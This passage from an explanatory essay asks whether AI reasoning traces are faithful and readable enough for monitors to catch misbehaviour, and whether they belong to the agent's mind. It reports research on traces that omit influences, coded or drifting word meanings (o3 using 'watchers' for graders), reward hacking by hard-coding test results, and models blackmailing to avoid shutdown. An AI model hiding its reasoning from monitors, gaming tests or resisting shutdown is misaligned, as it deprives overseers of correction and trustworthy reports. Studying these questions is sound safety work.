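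On the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required a trace. An entry called "query on thyroxine", which concerns treatment with a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never included either as part of the reasoning, so both scores were close to zero. On the task with 48 illnesses, the scores for sex and age were also well below 1.

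The judge, another language model, counted an attribute only if the model used it in its reasoning. Models often begin a trace by listing all the patient's details, so a trace may mention the patient's sex without any sign that it mattered. People who checked a sample of the judge's labels agreed with 93% to 95% of them.

The defence from necessity, in its original form, can't explain these omissions, because the model needed its trace to reach the diagnoses. But the patient's sex might still have affected the answer separately, at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took thyroid traces that the model had written when the question didn't mention the patient's sex, and cut them off at the point where the model's preferred answer stopped changing. They then added the patient's sex to the question and asked for an immediate answer.

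The researchers also kept the old key-value cache entries for the trace text. Otherwise the network would have reprocessed the same words in light of the patient's sex, and the influence could have come through the new activations.

Adding the attribute at this late stage produced only about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the entry about thyroxine. Most of the influence therefore arose while the model was writing the trace, which puts these omissions at Level 2 or above.

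The test holds both the words and the stored activations fixed, so it doesn't show which of them carried the influence. The patient's sex may have changed what the model wrote, or it may have changed the activations while leaving the words much the same. A monitor could find evidence of the influence in the text only in the first case.

The thyroid traces were therefore necessary vehicles and incomplete reports at the same time, like the words on Levy and colleagues' whiteboard.

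Such an omission can be harmless. Normal ranges for some laboratory results differ between men and women, and a doctor may read a result with the right range in mind without saying so. Bürger and colleagues consider it possible that the network does the same. The attribute might instead slightly bias the reasoning, or the network might reason about it explicitly without putting that reasoning into words. Their experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

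### Sustained reasoning about one matter

Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become monitorable at Level 3.m if m is large enough, because it should be hard for a model to keep a matter out of the text when it has to think about it for many steps in a row. This would reconcile their results with those of Emmons and colleagues, who very probably tested influences at Level 3.m, such as a hint that takes a long calculation to decode.

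They haven't tested this hypothesis, and they expect it to hold only if training hasn't pushed the model to hide its reasoning, the model has little control over what its trace says, and the text remains readable. Even at Level 3.m, a model could in principle write about something else while its activations carry the relevant reasoning. Some models can do this to a limited extent while writing dots.

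R shows that an attribute influenced some answers, but a good trace only needs to mention the important influences. The scores therefore also depend on Bürger and colleagues' assumption that an attribute is important if it systematically pushes the model toward the target answer and its total effect isn't tiny. To exclude tiny effects, they left out any case in which the attribute raised the probability of the target answer by less than 8 percentage points. This makes the assumption more plausible, but an attribute could still change the outcome of many close decisions without being a main reason for any of them.

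A high score can also be misleading, because the metric doesn't penalize a model for calling unimportant attributes important. A model that described every attribute as important in every trace would score 1, but a reader wouldn't learn which ones mattered. The low scores on the thyroid task are therefore more informative than high scores would have been.

All the tasks were harmless, and the largest model tested had 31 billion parameters. Nobody has yet measured the level of necessity for real misbehaviour, which may vary from case to case. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model that cheats on a programming task. It may need a long trace to understand the task and realize it can't solve it, but then write the expected test results straight into its code without further planning. The cheating would then be at Level 1, however long the trace. Cheating that took many steps to plan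 would be at Level 3.m, where they expect a monitor to do better.

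## Whether the words mean to the model what they mean to a reader

A trace could include every step and still mislead a reader if the model uses its words in a different sense than the reader does. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with another version of their Catalan function. It adds 10 to each result before writing it down, and subtracts 10 from every number in the list before each calculation. The list then contains 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead of 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. At the end, the function subtracts 10 from the last number and correctly reports 42.

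The code doesn't harm the computation, but a reader who takes the listed numbers literally gets every one wrong. Someone who knew the rule for the series could notice the problem, because applying the rule to 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 gives 1,002, not 52. Most sentences in a reasoning trace can't be checked this way. Levy and colleagues suggest that when a model writes that it needs to reconsider its approach, it might be using the phrase as code for something else.

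### Why the human meaning comes first

A model's chain of thought probably uses words with their ordinary meanings, at least to begin with, though a model could use them as a code. Language models first learn words by predicting human text. To predict how a story continues after "the door was locked", a model has to treat "locked" roughly as the writer did. Otherwise, it will give too much probability to continuations in which people walk straight in. Its later reasoning in text builds on these meanings.

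A private code would also be hard to learn by trial and error. Writing 11 for 1 helps only if the network subtracts 10 when it reads the number back. Until it has learned to do both, the code causes mistakes, and training should discourage it. This obstacle doesn't apply to meanings that shift a little at a time.

*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* looked for hidden codes in the wording of traces by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experimenters took 10,000 traces in which an early version of the model solved mathematics problems correctly, and had another Claude model rewrite them in a standard style. They then trained the base model, which had not yet learned to reason at length, on either the original or the rewritten traces. If the style of the originals had carried extra information, for instance in the choice between bullets and numbers, training on the rewritten traces should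 have led to lower accuracy. Accuracy was nearly the same. Models trained to leave the trace empty or to count to 3,000 did poorly, so the content of the traces mattered.

However, a rewriter keeps the numbers, so the coded Catalan list would have passed this test. The result is evidence against codes hidden in a trace's style, but not against the possibility that its words and numbers stand for something other than their usual meanings.

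The lock experiments provide some evidence that the words mean to the model what they mean to a reader. Agents given reasoning written for an unlocked file often moved the file, as a human reader of that reasoning would expect.

### Traces that belong to other problems

A model that has never learned human language doesn't have this head start, and researchers can teach it to write traces unrelated to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving the path, the model wrote a trace in the format of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing the squares the search considers. A program can check whether each line of the trace is valid for the maze. A second training set paired each of its 500,000 mazes with the correct path but the trace of a different maze.

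Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, did the same with artificial school mathematics problems, whose solutions a program can also check step by step. They trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations.

| Test | Trained on correct traces | Trained on swapped traces | Trained without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes like those in training | 79.9% | 83.3% | 10.0% |
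| Mathematics, up to 15 operations | 100.0% | 81.7% | 87.6% |
| Mathematics, exactly 15 operations | 98.8% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| Mathematics, 20 operations | 83.3% | 16.5% | 18.0% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet in the mazes, writing irrelevant text raised accuracy from 10% to 83%. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such text as thought, suggests that the improvement may come from a consistent pattern in the training data rather than from the meaning of the trace. In support of this, Valmeekam and colleagues found that swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, which recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. The extra forward passes may also have helped, as they do with filler.

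The mathematics results suggest the opposite. The 82% score is lower than the 88% for models that wrote no trace at all. On problems of 15 operations, the models with swapped traces did little better than a program that always answers zero, which would score about 15%. These models seem to have solved the short problems without using the traces they wrote. On long problems, where a model most needs its text, only traces about the right problem gave nearly perfect scores.

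But partly unreadable text can still help. Puduppully and colleagues trained other models on traces in which roughly the first 30% of the sentences had their tokens shuffled. These models solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for models without traces. The later sentences were intact but built on earlier quantities, so the models must have recovered those quantities from the shuffled text or worked them out internally.

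Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones and still got the answer right. On problems of 23 operations, 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. About half of those traces passed every check of format and arithmetic and failed only when compared with the problem. For example, a trace might calculate a manatee's organs using the number of manatees in a marsh instead of the number of salivary glands, and still get the right total if both numbers are 21. Because of such errors, a correct answer and a tidy trace are weak evidence that the trace means what it appears to. The errors could be plain mistakes, though, so they don't show that the words had a private meaning.

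These small models provide little evidence about what happens after training on human language. But Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from human language, on the maze data and report largely similar results. *Shape of Thought* gives a less surprising explanation for why language models can learn from wrong traces. Many such traces contain mostly valid steps, and if another model wrote them, their style may be easier for a model to learn from than a human's.

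### What rewarding only the answer allows

Reinforcement learning could later shift a reasoning model's words away from ordinary usage, because a reward for the final answer alone doesn't favour a clear trace over an equally useful obscure one. Valmeekam and colleagues applied this kind of training to a maze model that had learned from correct traces. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. In a second model, trained on a different type of maze, accuracy also rose, but the traces stayed as valid as before.

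Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tried to work out how far such training can take a model from human language. They define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[ D( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

where x is a question, P gives the probability of each possible trace and answer in human writing, and π gives the model's probability for the same text. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and E averages it over questions. Drift is large when the model almost never writes what people would write.

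Researchers have proved that training by imitation puts a finite limit on how far a model's chain of thought can drift from human language, because the examples it imitates are a fixed distance from human language. Reinforcement learning on answers alone sets no limit. They also proved that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they conclude that developers can't protect readability without losing some performance.

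That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports, because the definition of drift covers answers as well as traces. Suppose people get a question wrong 5% of the time, and a model becomes increasingly certain of the right answer. As its probability of making the human mistake approaches zero, its drift grows without limit, even if every word in its traces keeps its meaning. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in their proof can lie entirely in the answers, but they reply that if a model wrote human-like traces for a problem most people get wrong and then answered correctly, its traces would have to mean something new. This may be true of such problems, but it doesn't apply to problems that people usually solve.

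Sullivan and Koller's experiments provide some evidence about when drift occurs. They trained three small base models on school mathematics, using imitation in some runs and reinforcement learning in others. They then gave three other models parts of each trace, without the question, and had them predict which answer the trace led to. Llama's and Gemma's traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, but for Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, while the other two had to learn something new, so Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift comes with learning new abilities.

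A trace can also be hard to follow because it is badly reasoned. Comparing versions with similar accuracy partly controlled for this, but confusion can still be hard to tell apart from a new use of words. In one example, a trained Llama model referred to the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog, which could be either.

Another experiment tested whether copies of a model could interpret each other's chains of thought. The copies started from the same network, trained on the same problems, and differed only in random choices made during training. For Llama and Gemma, copies trained by reinforcement learning interpreted each other's reasoning less well than copies trained by imitation. If a code or dialect develops this way, even a closely related model may not share it.

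### Gibberish and ordinary words with new uses

Larger models have produced much stranger text, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's o3. Participants in the discussion of the forum essay *The unintelligibility is ours* cited such phrases as evidence of drift. One participant who had studied o3 said that the repetition seemed to come almost entirely from later safety training, but that words had already changed meaning during the earlier reinforcement learning.

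*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a shift in how o3 used certain words during reinforcement learning. Early in training, the model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and increasingly for whoever or whatever outside the task's story might be grading or monitoring it. It also used "Redwood", the name of the safety organization, for almost anything related to AI safety or testing.

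These words may mislead a reader more than gibberish does, because a reader can tell from gibberish that something is wrong. One of the tasks was a game played for points, so a reader could easily take "scoreboard" to mean the game's scoreboard. OpenAI's researchers had to read many traces by hand to discover the new uses. Still, the new meanings are close to the old ones. "Watchers" for monitors is a metaphor that a person might use, unlike 11 for 1.

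Some of the evidence that other models write gibberish has failed to replicate. An earlier paper reported that DeepSeek R1 often wrote unreadable traces on difficult science questions. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the test with a different company running the model. Traces rated highly illegible fell from 20% to zero and wrong answers from 40% to 29%, which suggests that the company running the model in the earlier test had set it up badly. The earlier paper's author found this convincing, though he noted that unreadable text might still help a model even if readable text would help it more.

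People still disagree about whether rewarding only answers makes meanings drift by default. In the forum discussion, one side pointed out that models from many other developers, including Google, xAI and several Chinese companies, write much more readable traces than o3. The other side replied that those developers may have trained their models to write readable traces, so their readability is weak evidence about what happens without such training. A participant objected that if possible hidden training can explain every readable model, no observation could count against drift. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that rewarding only answers can change what a model's words refer to and did so in at least one leading model.

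### Goals stored as sentences

Changes of meaning matter most when the words describe a goal. In 2023, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents would be easier to understand and control than other advanced AI systems. They used "language agent" to mean a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores beliefs, desires and plans as sentences. The program determines which sentences serve as goals and when the model receives them. You could therefore learn an agent's goals by reading its files, and give it a new goal by writing one.

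One objection was that English text need not affect a system in the way its ordinary meaning suggests. Suppose a programmer changes an agent's task list so that it stores the opposite of each task and reverses each entry when the agent reads it. If the stored entry is "Do not write a poem about existential risk", the agent will write the poem.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that they didn't need the sentences to have exactly their ordinary meanings. They argued that each agent's architecture provides a translation. Someone who knows that this agent reverses its tasks can read the entry correctly, and can give the agent a goal by storing its opposite.

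The reply works for this example because the reversal is a few lines of code that anyone can inspect. A reasoning model has no separate code that interprets its trace. The same network writes and reads the words, and its response to them depends on billions of parameters. Its architecture is the same whether it uses 1 or 11 for the first Catalan number. The separately trained copies in Sullivan and Koller's experiment also shared an architecture, yet they couldn't read each other's traces equally well. So a translation would have to come from what training did to the particular network.

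In principle, a network's parameters determine how it will respond to any text, so they contain the information needed for a translation. It may not be possible to extract that information in a useful form. The reversed task list follows the same rule for every entry. By contrast, *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, describes o3's odd vocabulary as shifting with context without ever settling into a stable dictionary. A reader may then need a different translation for each situation.

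You can test a proposed translation by changing the text. If you change 15 to 16 in the coded Catalan list, the next number becomes 54, as it should if 15 stands for 5. Similar tests are possible on a model's trace, but they are harder when a word has several uses and the model can correct or ignore an edit. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reply is therefore less reassuring about reasoning models than about the agents they described. It shows that text need not stay unreadable after its meaning changes, but it doesn't show that an overseer will have the translation when it is needed.

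### Reading "I intend to"

Suppose a coding agent writes, "I intend to fix the bug without changing the tests." If agents that write this do leave the tests alone, the ordinary reading of the sentence is good enough to predict what they do next. But a goal should also guide an agent when circumstances change, so evidence of a goal would have to show that the agent still leaves the tests alone when changing them is the easiest way to finish.

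Plans seem to be better evidence than stated motives. *Thought Branches* studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where they could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The researchers resampled each sentence, as Bogdan and colleagues had done, but also identified the continuations in which its content never reappeared. Claims such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to remove, and removing them barely changed how often the models blackmailed someone. Sentences that set out a plan for the blackmail had a larger effect.

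This result means that a dramatic statement of motive may contribute little to the action that follows it. The models could still have had a drive to preserve themselves. The experiment removed the sentences about survival but left the threat of shutdown in the prompt, and the network could have responded to the threat without writing about it.

Readers can't easily tell which steps in a reasoning trace the model depended on. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) compared the links people saw between steps with the model's actual dependencies. Levy and colleagues report that people failed to identify those dependencies.

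A model's goal can remain uncertain even when its words are clear and its actions match its plan. In one of OpenAI's tests, the instructions told o3 not to use code for intermediate calculations. The model wrote that someone might inspect the conversation and see that it had used code, and decided that it had better comply. It might have wanted to follow the instructions, or only to avoid being caught breaking them. Rereading the trace won't show which, but researchers might find out by running the same task after convincing the model that nobody can see its code.

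## Whether the trace is part of the agent's mind

Experiments can show that a model acts on its reasoning text, that it needs the text for some tasks, and that the text omits some of what influenced the answer. Whether the text is part of the agent's mind is partly a philosophical question. Clark and Chalmers argued that things outside a person's body can be part of the person's mind, first for cognitive processes and then for beliefs. A reasoning trace could qualify as part of one but not the other. Neither argument requires the external part to be conscious. People retrieve memories and find words without being aware of how they do it, and most researchers still call these processes cognitive.

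### Extended processes and extended beliefs

The argument about processes adds a third way of rotating a Tetris shape, besides picturing it and pressing the button: a hypothetical brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers expect readers to agree that using the implant would be as much a part of thinking as picturing the shape. But the button does the same job as the implant, and the only obvious difference is that the button is outside the skull. Citing that difference to show that using the button isn't part of thinking would assume the point in dispute.

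They likewise conclude that a Scrabble player's shuffling of the tiles is part of the player's thought. You could instead describe it as a series of actions that each give the brain something new to look at, but nobody would describe a similar process inside the head so laboriously.

Someone could accept all this and still hold that beliefs are in the head. Clark and Chalmers use Otto to argue against this view. We explain Inga's walk to 53rd Street by her wish to see the exhibition and her belief about the address. We could explain Otto's walk differently, by his wish to see the exhibition, his belief that the museum is at the address in his notebook, and the fact that this address is on 53rd Street. They think this takes "one step too many". Otto uses the notebook for nearly everything, so we would have to add the same step to every explanation of what he does, just as we would if we always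 mentioned that Inga had consulted her memory.

A trace contains possible examples for both arguments. When a model writes that 23 - 20 = 3 and then adds 6, writing the 3 and reading it back resembles shuffling the tiles. When an agent notes that a file is locked and leaves it alone ten commands later, the note resembles an entry in Otto's notebook. The claim about processes is easier to defend because a process can be over in seconds, while a belief has to remain available.

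Mark Rowlands's essay *The Extended Mind* (2009) defends only the claim about processes. For Rowlands, opening the notebook and finding the sentence is part of Otto's remembering, but the sentence is not itself a belief. On this view, writing a trace and reading it back could be part of a model's thinking, while a saved trace that no network is reading would be just text.

### The conditions on Otto's notebook

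Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. One is constant use, meaning that Otto seldom acts without consulting his notebook when it contains something relevant. The software gives a language model's network the whole context, including the trace, at every step, but the network may not use the trace. When researchers cut traces short, answers changed often on algebra problems but rarely on school science questions. A trace can therefore meet the condition on one task and fail it on another, even in the same model.

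A separate memory store can more plainly fail the condition of regular use. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) gave agents a store they could search at any time. The agents saved up to 17 items during a task but searched the store only once, and that search returned at most eight items. In the basic version of the experiment, every fact an agent missed was in the store but not in the search results. Otto would be in a similar position if he wrote everything down but opened his notebook only once a month.

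Otto can also get at the information easily. Clark and Chalmers imagine a woman whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. They say she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, as long as she can recall it without a struggle. A network can draw on any token in its context within a single forward pass, which is easier access than Otto has. However, models tend to miss facts in the middle of very long texts.

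Khan and Lipizzi argue that access to a store is easy enough for working memory only if a lookup takes much less time than a reasoning step, which lasts about a second. In one experiment, a program checked the store before each action to see whether the agent had already taken it, with a fixed time allowance for these checks. When the store answered almost instantly, the agent repeated none of its 12 actions. Adding 110 milliseconds to each check left too little time for even one, and the agent repeated 7.2 actions on average. Otto's notebook is too slow for working memory by this standard, and Khan and Lipizzi class it as extended long-term memory.

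The third feature is that Otto automatically endorses what he reads. In the lock experiments, agents acted on reasoning transplanted from a different history about as often as when that reasoning was true. Yet reasoning models also reread their own text, write "wait" and correct it. Occasional doubt doesn't disqualify a trace, since people second-guess their memories too. But a model that rechecked every line before relying on it would be treating its trace as evidence rather than memory.

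Finally, Otto consciously endorsed each entry in the past, and wrote it down for that reason. Nobody knows how to establish that a network consciously endorses anything. A weaker condition would be that the text is there because the network favoured it. That is true of a token with a probability of 0.98, but hardly of one that the sampler happened to draw at 0.02, and later forward passes process both the same way. Clark and Chalmers have doubts about requiring past conscious endorsement, because people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

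They don't use the list as a strict test. As a case loses these features, the word "belief" applies less clearly, and sometimes there may be no definite answer. A trace fits the first three well when the model is working near the limit of its ability, but much less well when the model could have answered without it.

### Text that someone else planted

Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe the new entries if somebody tampered with his notebook, but they leave the question open. The question is practical for language models, because experimenters insert sentences into traces and attackers hide instructions in web pages. Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, describes a simulated town of 25 agents run by ChatGPT. Each agent had a private text that served as its inner voice, and users could give an agent a new goal by writing into that text.

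Planted text can meet the first three conditions as well as the model's own text does. It is in the context at every step, it is easy to reach, and the model may act on it without question. Only the condition of past endorsement excludes it, so without that condition, planted text can count as part of the agent's mind.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues that there is trouble whether we keep or drop the requirement that Otto has accepted a notebook entry. If we drop it, Otto already believes the right phone number for every person listed, because he can easily ring directory assistance and he believes whatever the operator tells him. That is absurd. If we keep it, an entry becomes a belief through an act of acceptance inside Otto's head, and the notebook starts to look like a tool after all. Requiring only that Otto caused the entry to exist doesn't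 help, because one keystroke can create an enormous database that the person at the keyboard has never read.

Crediting a model that has a search engine with believing the whole web would be as absurd as crediting Otto with believing everything the operator could tell him. Text already in the context is a better candidate for belief. Clark and Chalmers also ask whether you believe the page in front of you before you read it, but a network processes a page as soon as the software adds it to the context.

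If a belief is defined by the role it plays, planted text that steers an agent should count as the agent's belief, at least while it does so. If a surgeon gave Inga a false memory of 51st Street and she set off for 51st Street, we would naturally explain this by saying she believed the museum was there. The text's origin still matters, because a planted plan can guide the agent but is not a record of how the agent arrived at it. An overseer who didn't know the plan was planted could correctly predict the agent's next action but be wrong about the reason for it.

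### Cause or component

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think that arguments for the extended mind rest on what critics call the coupling-constitution fallacy. Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, quotes their complaint that defenders describe an object coupled to a thinker and then simply conclude that the object is part of the thinker's cognition.

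The lock experiments are open to this objection. Swapping the trace changed what the agent did, so the trace was a cause of the action. But the opening message and the power supply were also causes, and nobody would call the power supply part of the agent's mind. Losing the trace would make the model perform worse, as losing the button would make a Tetris player perform worse, but so would losing the power supply.

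Rowlands replies that defenders aren't confusing causes with components but arguing that something people had classed as a cause is really a component. The reply is fair, but defenders still need a reason for the new classification, and more evidence of causation can't provide one. Khan and Lipizzi accept that this limit applies to their own timings. They claim only that a fast store fills the same role as the context window, which researchers already call the agent's working memory.

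### Borrowed meaning

Adams and Aizawa also require thoughts to have content of their own. The words "53rd Street" in the notebook mean what they do because of how English speakers use them. On Adams and Aizawa's view, the meaning of Inga's memory doesn't depend on anyone's conventions. A trace in English seems to fail this requirement for the same reason the notebook does.

However, a network can use a word differently from the convention. In the altered Catalan function of Levy and colleagues, 11 stands for 1 because of what the function does with it, whatever a reader takes it to mean. OpenAI's o3 came to use "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it. It is less clear whether such a use gives the network content of its own. Rowlands allows that a state can get its content from its history and still own it, so long as it didn't take the content from other things that already had content.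 Training on human sentences looks very much like taking content from things that already had it.

Another reply from Rowlands doesn't depend on the meaning of the outside symbols. He discusses Peruvian officials who stored information in knotted cords. The knots have borrowed meaning, but an official who reads one forms a perception and then a belief, and these have content of their own. Rowlands thinks that is enough, because no defender of the thesis claims that anything wholly outside a thinker is cognitive by itself. In a model, the activations the network computes as it reads the trace would have to fill the role of the official's belief, so the dispute would be about whether the activations, rather than the tokens, have content of their own.

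Clark (2006) argues in *Material Symbols* that conventional symbols can be parts of a thought. You probably can't picture 98 things clearly enough to distinguish them from 97. To think that 98 is one more than 97, you seem to need the number words, along with a rough sense of quantity. In a study by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, Russian-English bilinguals practised sums in one of their two languages. They were later much faster in that language when the answer had to be exact, but switching languages made no difference when a rough estimate was enough.

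Clark takes this as evidence that people don't translate the words into some inner code and then discard them. He compares language to a spade, which helps a gardener dig without the gardener's body having to copy what the spade does. A critic could object that the words in the study were images in the speakers' heads, and Clark agrees that such images sometimes play this role. The objection doesn't apply to a trace, because a token has to leave the network before the first layer can use it.

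### Tools that a mind uses

Rupert accepts that people depend heavily on their surroundings when they think, but he holds that the surroundings remain outside the mind. Philosophers call this view embedded cognition. He points out that you need to know about the German economy in the 1920s to understand why Germany invaded Poland in 1939, but that economy was not part of the invasion. If embedded cognition explains everything that extended cognition does, he prefers it as the less radical view.

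He also thinks that memory inside the head and storage outside it are too different to belong to one scientific category. For example, people keep track of a conversation in their heads. If someone instead wrote everything down in a notebook and leafed back for the relevant part, the conversation would break down.

Language models easily do something very like this. Every word of a conversation goes into the context, and the network reads back through it for each token it writes. The only private record faster than the text is the key-value cache, which the network can recompute from the text.

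Another of Rupert's examples applies better to language models. People remember a pair of words more easily if they make up a sentence linking them. Rupert argues that some notebook systems would show no such effect, and that in any that did, it would be accidental rather than a defining feature. A model might show something similar if it used its own reasoning better than the same information from another source. In the lock experiments, an accurate table of the locks helped much less than fresh reasoning. But the table contained no plan, so the comparison doesn't show whether it matters who wrote the text.

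Rowlands answers that differences of this kind are what make outside aids useful. People write things down because a written record lasts while memories fade. Similarly, a trace would add little if it did only what a forward pass can do. It is useful because it lets a result from the last layer return to the first. This answers one objection to counting the trace as part of the agent's mind, but doesn't yet give a reason to count it.

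### A mark of the cognitive

To supply that reason, Rowlands proposes a mark of the cognitive, a set of conditions that are jointly enough to make a process cognitive:

1. The process manipulates and transforms things that carry information.
2. Its proper function is to make information available that was not available before, either to the thinker or to later processing.
3. It does this by producing a representation in the thinker.
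4. The process belongs to that thinker.

Rowlands takes the first three conditions from mainstream research on the brain, in particular David Marr's theory of vision. Marr described how the visual system turns the image on the retina into a series of richer sketches, each containing information that the next stage can use. Rowlands chose a theory of processes inside the head so that nobody could accuse him of designing the conditions to include notebooks.

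The apple sum meets the first condition, since the model turns two numbers into a third. The second condition concerns a process's proper function, which is what the process is for, given the history that explains why it exists. A process can have a proper function even if it often fails to carry it out. Reinforcement learning gives reasoning models roughly the right kind of history, because it strengthens whatever writing led to correct answers. A polite opening phrase that training never selected for its effect on the answer would have no such function, so part of a trace could meet the second condition while the rest did not. The third condition depends on whether the network's activations are representations with content of their own.

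The fourth condition is meant to exclude cases like the telescope. A telescope's mirrors turn one image into another, which makes information available and helps the astronomer perceive Saturn's rings. This satisfies the first three conditions, but few people would say that the mirrors are thinking. Rowlands replies that what happens inside the telescope doesn't belong to the astronomer in the right way. He admits that the right way is very hard to define, and argues that people who believe the mind is confined to the head have the same difficulty.

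Asking whether a telescope is part of an astronomer's mind assumes that we already know who the astronomer is. The question is harder for a language model and its chain-of-thought text because we don't already know what the agent is.

### Otto had a mind before the notebook

Otto already wants to see the exhibition when he opens his notebook. He can see the page, knows how to read, and remembers that he has a notebook. If he lost it, he would be worse off, but he would still be the same person.

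If a model's context is removed, its parameters still hold a vast general knowledge of language and the world, but the network no longer has the problem it was solving, the plan it had made or the request it was answering. In Otto's case, that would be like keeping his wish to see the exhibition in the notebook along with the address.

The parameters carry information from one step to the next, but they are the same for every user and every conversation, so they can't distinguish an agent that has just decided to check a lock from one that has just decided to move a file. In the standard loop, only the text can. The extended mind thesis says that a mind can spread beyond its usual boundary, but it is uncertain whether there is a mind here for the text to extend, or where its usual boundary would be.

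### Three places to draw the boundary

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 text on AI agents, raises the question of which unit to analyze, because a system can have abilities that the bare model lacks. Its example is the cooperative card game Hanabi. Models failed to coordinate until developers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking, after which they played reasonably well. You could draw the agent's boundary in at least three places.

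| Boundary | The trace | A memory file |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone | Outside, so possibly an extension | Outside, so possibly an extension |
| The network with its running context | Inside | Outside until the software loads it |
| The whole agent, with files and tools | Inside | Inside |

If the agent is the network alone, the trace corresponds to Otto's notebook and all the arguments about Otto apply. But the network alone is a poor candidate for an agent, because the same parameters may be helping one user plan a wedding and another contest a parking fine. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the thing you talk to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. He credits such entities with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

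Drawing the boundary around the network and its context fits this idea better, and theorists usually describe the system this way. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the standard model treats the context and the part that makes decisions as a single entity, and proves that a model with a limited context is equivalent to a finite automaton. Each possible context is one state of the automaton. With 100,000 different tokens and room for 1,000 of them, there are 10^5000 ways to fill the context, so the limit matters more in principle than in practice. On this description, the trace is part of the machine's state rather than something the machine consults.

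If the agent is the network plus its context, the trace is inside the agent, and the agent's mind doesn't extend beyond the agent. The trace corresponds to Inga's memory rather than Otto's notebook, and you don't need the parity principle to count it as part of the mind. One problem is that the context also contains the user's question and any web pages the agent has opened, so these would be inside the agent too. You could exclude them by counting only what the model wrote, but the network reads all the text in its context in the same way.

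The question of whether external records can be part of a mind also arises for an agent with files and tools, because it has to look things up. *The Library Theorem* (2026) holds that a model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system from the model alone, and derives an exponential advantage for the combination. It also requires that the model actually consult the files, a condition that resembles one of Clark and Chalmers's. A model that skips the lookup and relies on what it learned in training doesn't form a single system with the files.

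Developers can ensure that an agent consults its store by writing the lookup into its code, whereas Otto has to develop a habit of checking his notebook. In Khan and Lipizzi's experiment with repeated actions, a program consulted the store every time and acted on the result, so constant use and endorsement were built in. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) describes language agents that store their beliefs, desires and plans as sentences. An account of such an agent that ignored these files would omit most of what explains its behaviour over days or weeks.

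The best boundary for the agent's mind seems to depend on what you want to explain. For a single conversation, it is the network and its context, because the network alone has no record of what it is doing. For a project that runs over many conversations, it also includes the files. The claim that a person's mind extends beyond the skull is surprising because everyone recognizes the skull as a boundary. A language model has no comparable physical boundary, since the software could keep the list of tokens on another computer without changing the output.

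### Language models as inner speech

Buckner argues that the language model is one component of a larger possible agent, rather than an agent that uses text as a tool. In his view, the model does for that agent what inner speech does for a person.

Buckner calls language models "agent smoothies" because they reflect the writing of millions of people with different outlooks. He thinks this makes them unsuited to being agents, as does their lack of lasting memories of their own, stable senses and goals that they pursue over time. A chatbot may reply angrily to an insult, but if you delete the insult from the context, the anger disappears. Buckner is describing models such as GPT-3 and allows that later ones may fit the description less well. Many current agents keep memories and pursue a goal for hours, partly because developers have added the kinds of components he recommends.

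His account of inner speech comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Small children often talk to themselves. Jean Piaget saw this as immature conversation that they would grow out of, while Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems and later turned into silent speech. A child learning to tie shoelaces may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears, which keeps the steps in order and directs the child's attention to the right loop.

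Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google, worked in a similar way. One component described the scene in words, another reported whether the last action had succeeded, and a language model read all this and wrote the next step. People could add instructions to the same text. When a block was too heavy to lift, the model proposed finding a lighter one. If anything here has a mind, it is presumably the whole robot, whose parts coordinate through the text. The language model didn't write most of that text, so on this view a sentence can be part of the robot's thinking even if the model didn't write it.

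Buckner concludes that inner speech is one strategy for thinking among several. Some people report almost no inner speech, and they do worse on tasks that involve rhymes or remembering words, but about as well as others at switching between tasks. Written reasoning may likewise be only one strategy for the strongest language models, which can now solve hard mathematics problems with no written working.

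He also doesn't think inner speech has to work through its meaning. He cites the experiment in which small transformers learned to use rows of dots, and suggests that "um" and other fillers may likewise give people time to think. Inner speech is therefore a weaker guarantee of openness than it sounds, because someone could overhear every word of it and still miss the computation that took place during the pauses.

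### A part of the mind can be a poor report

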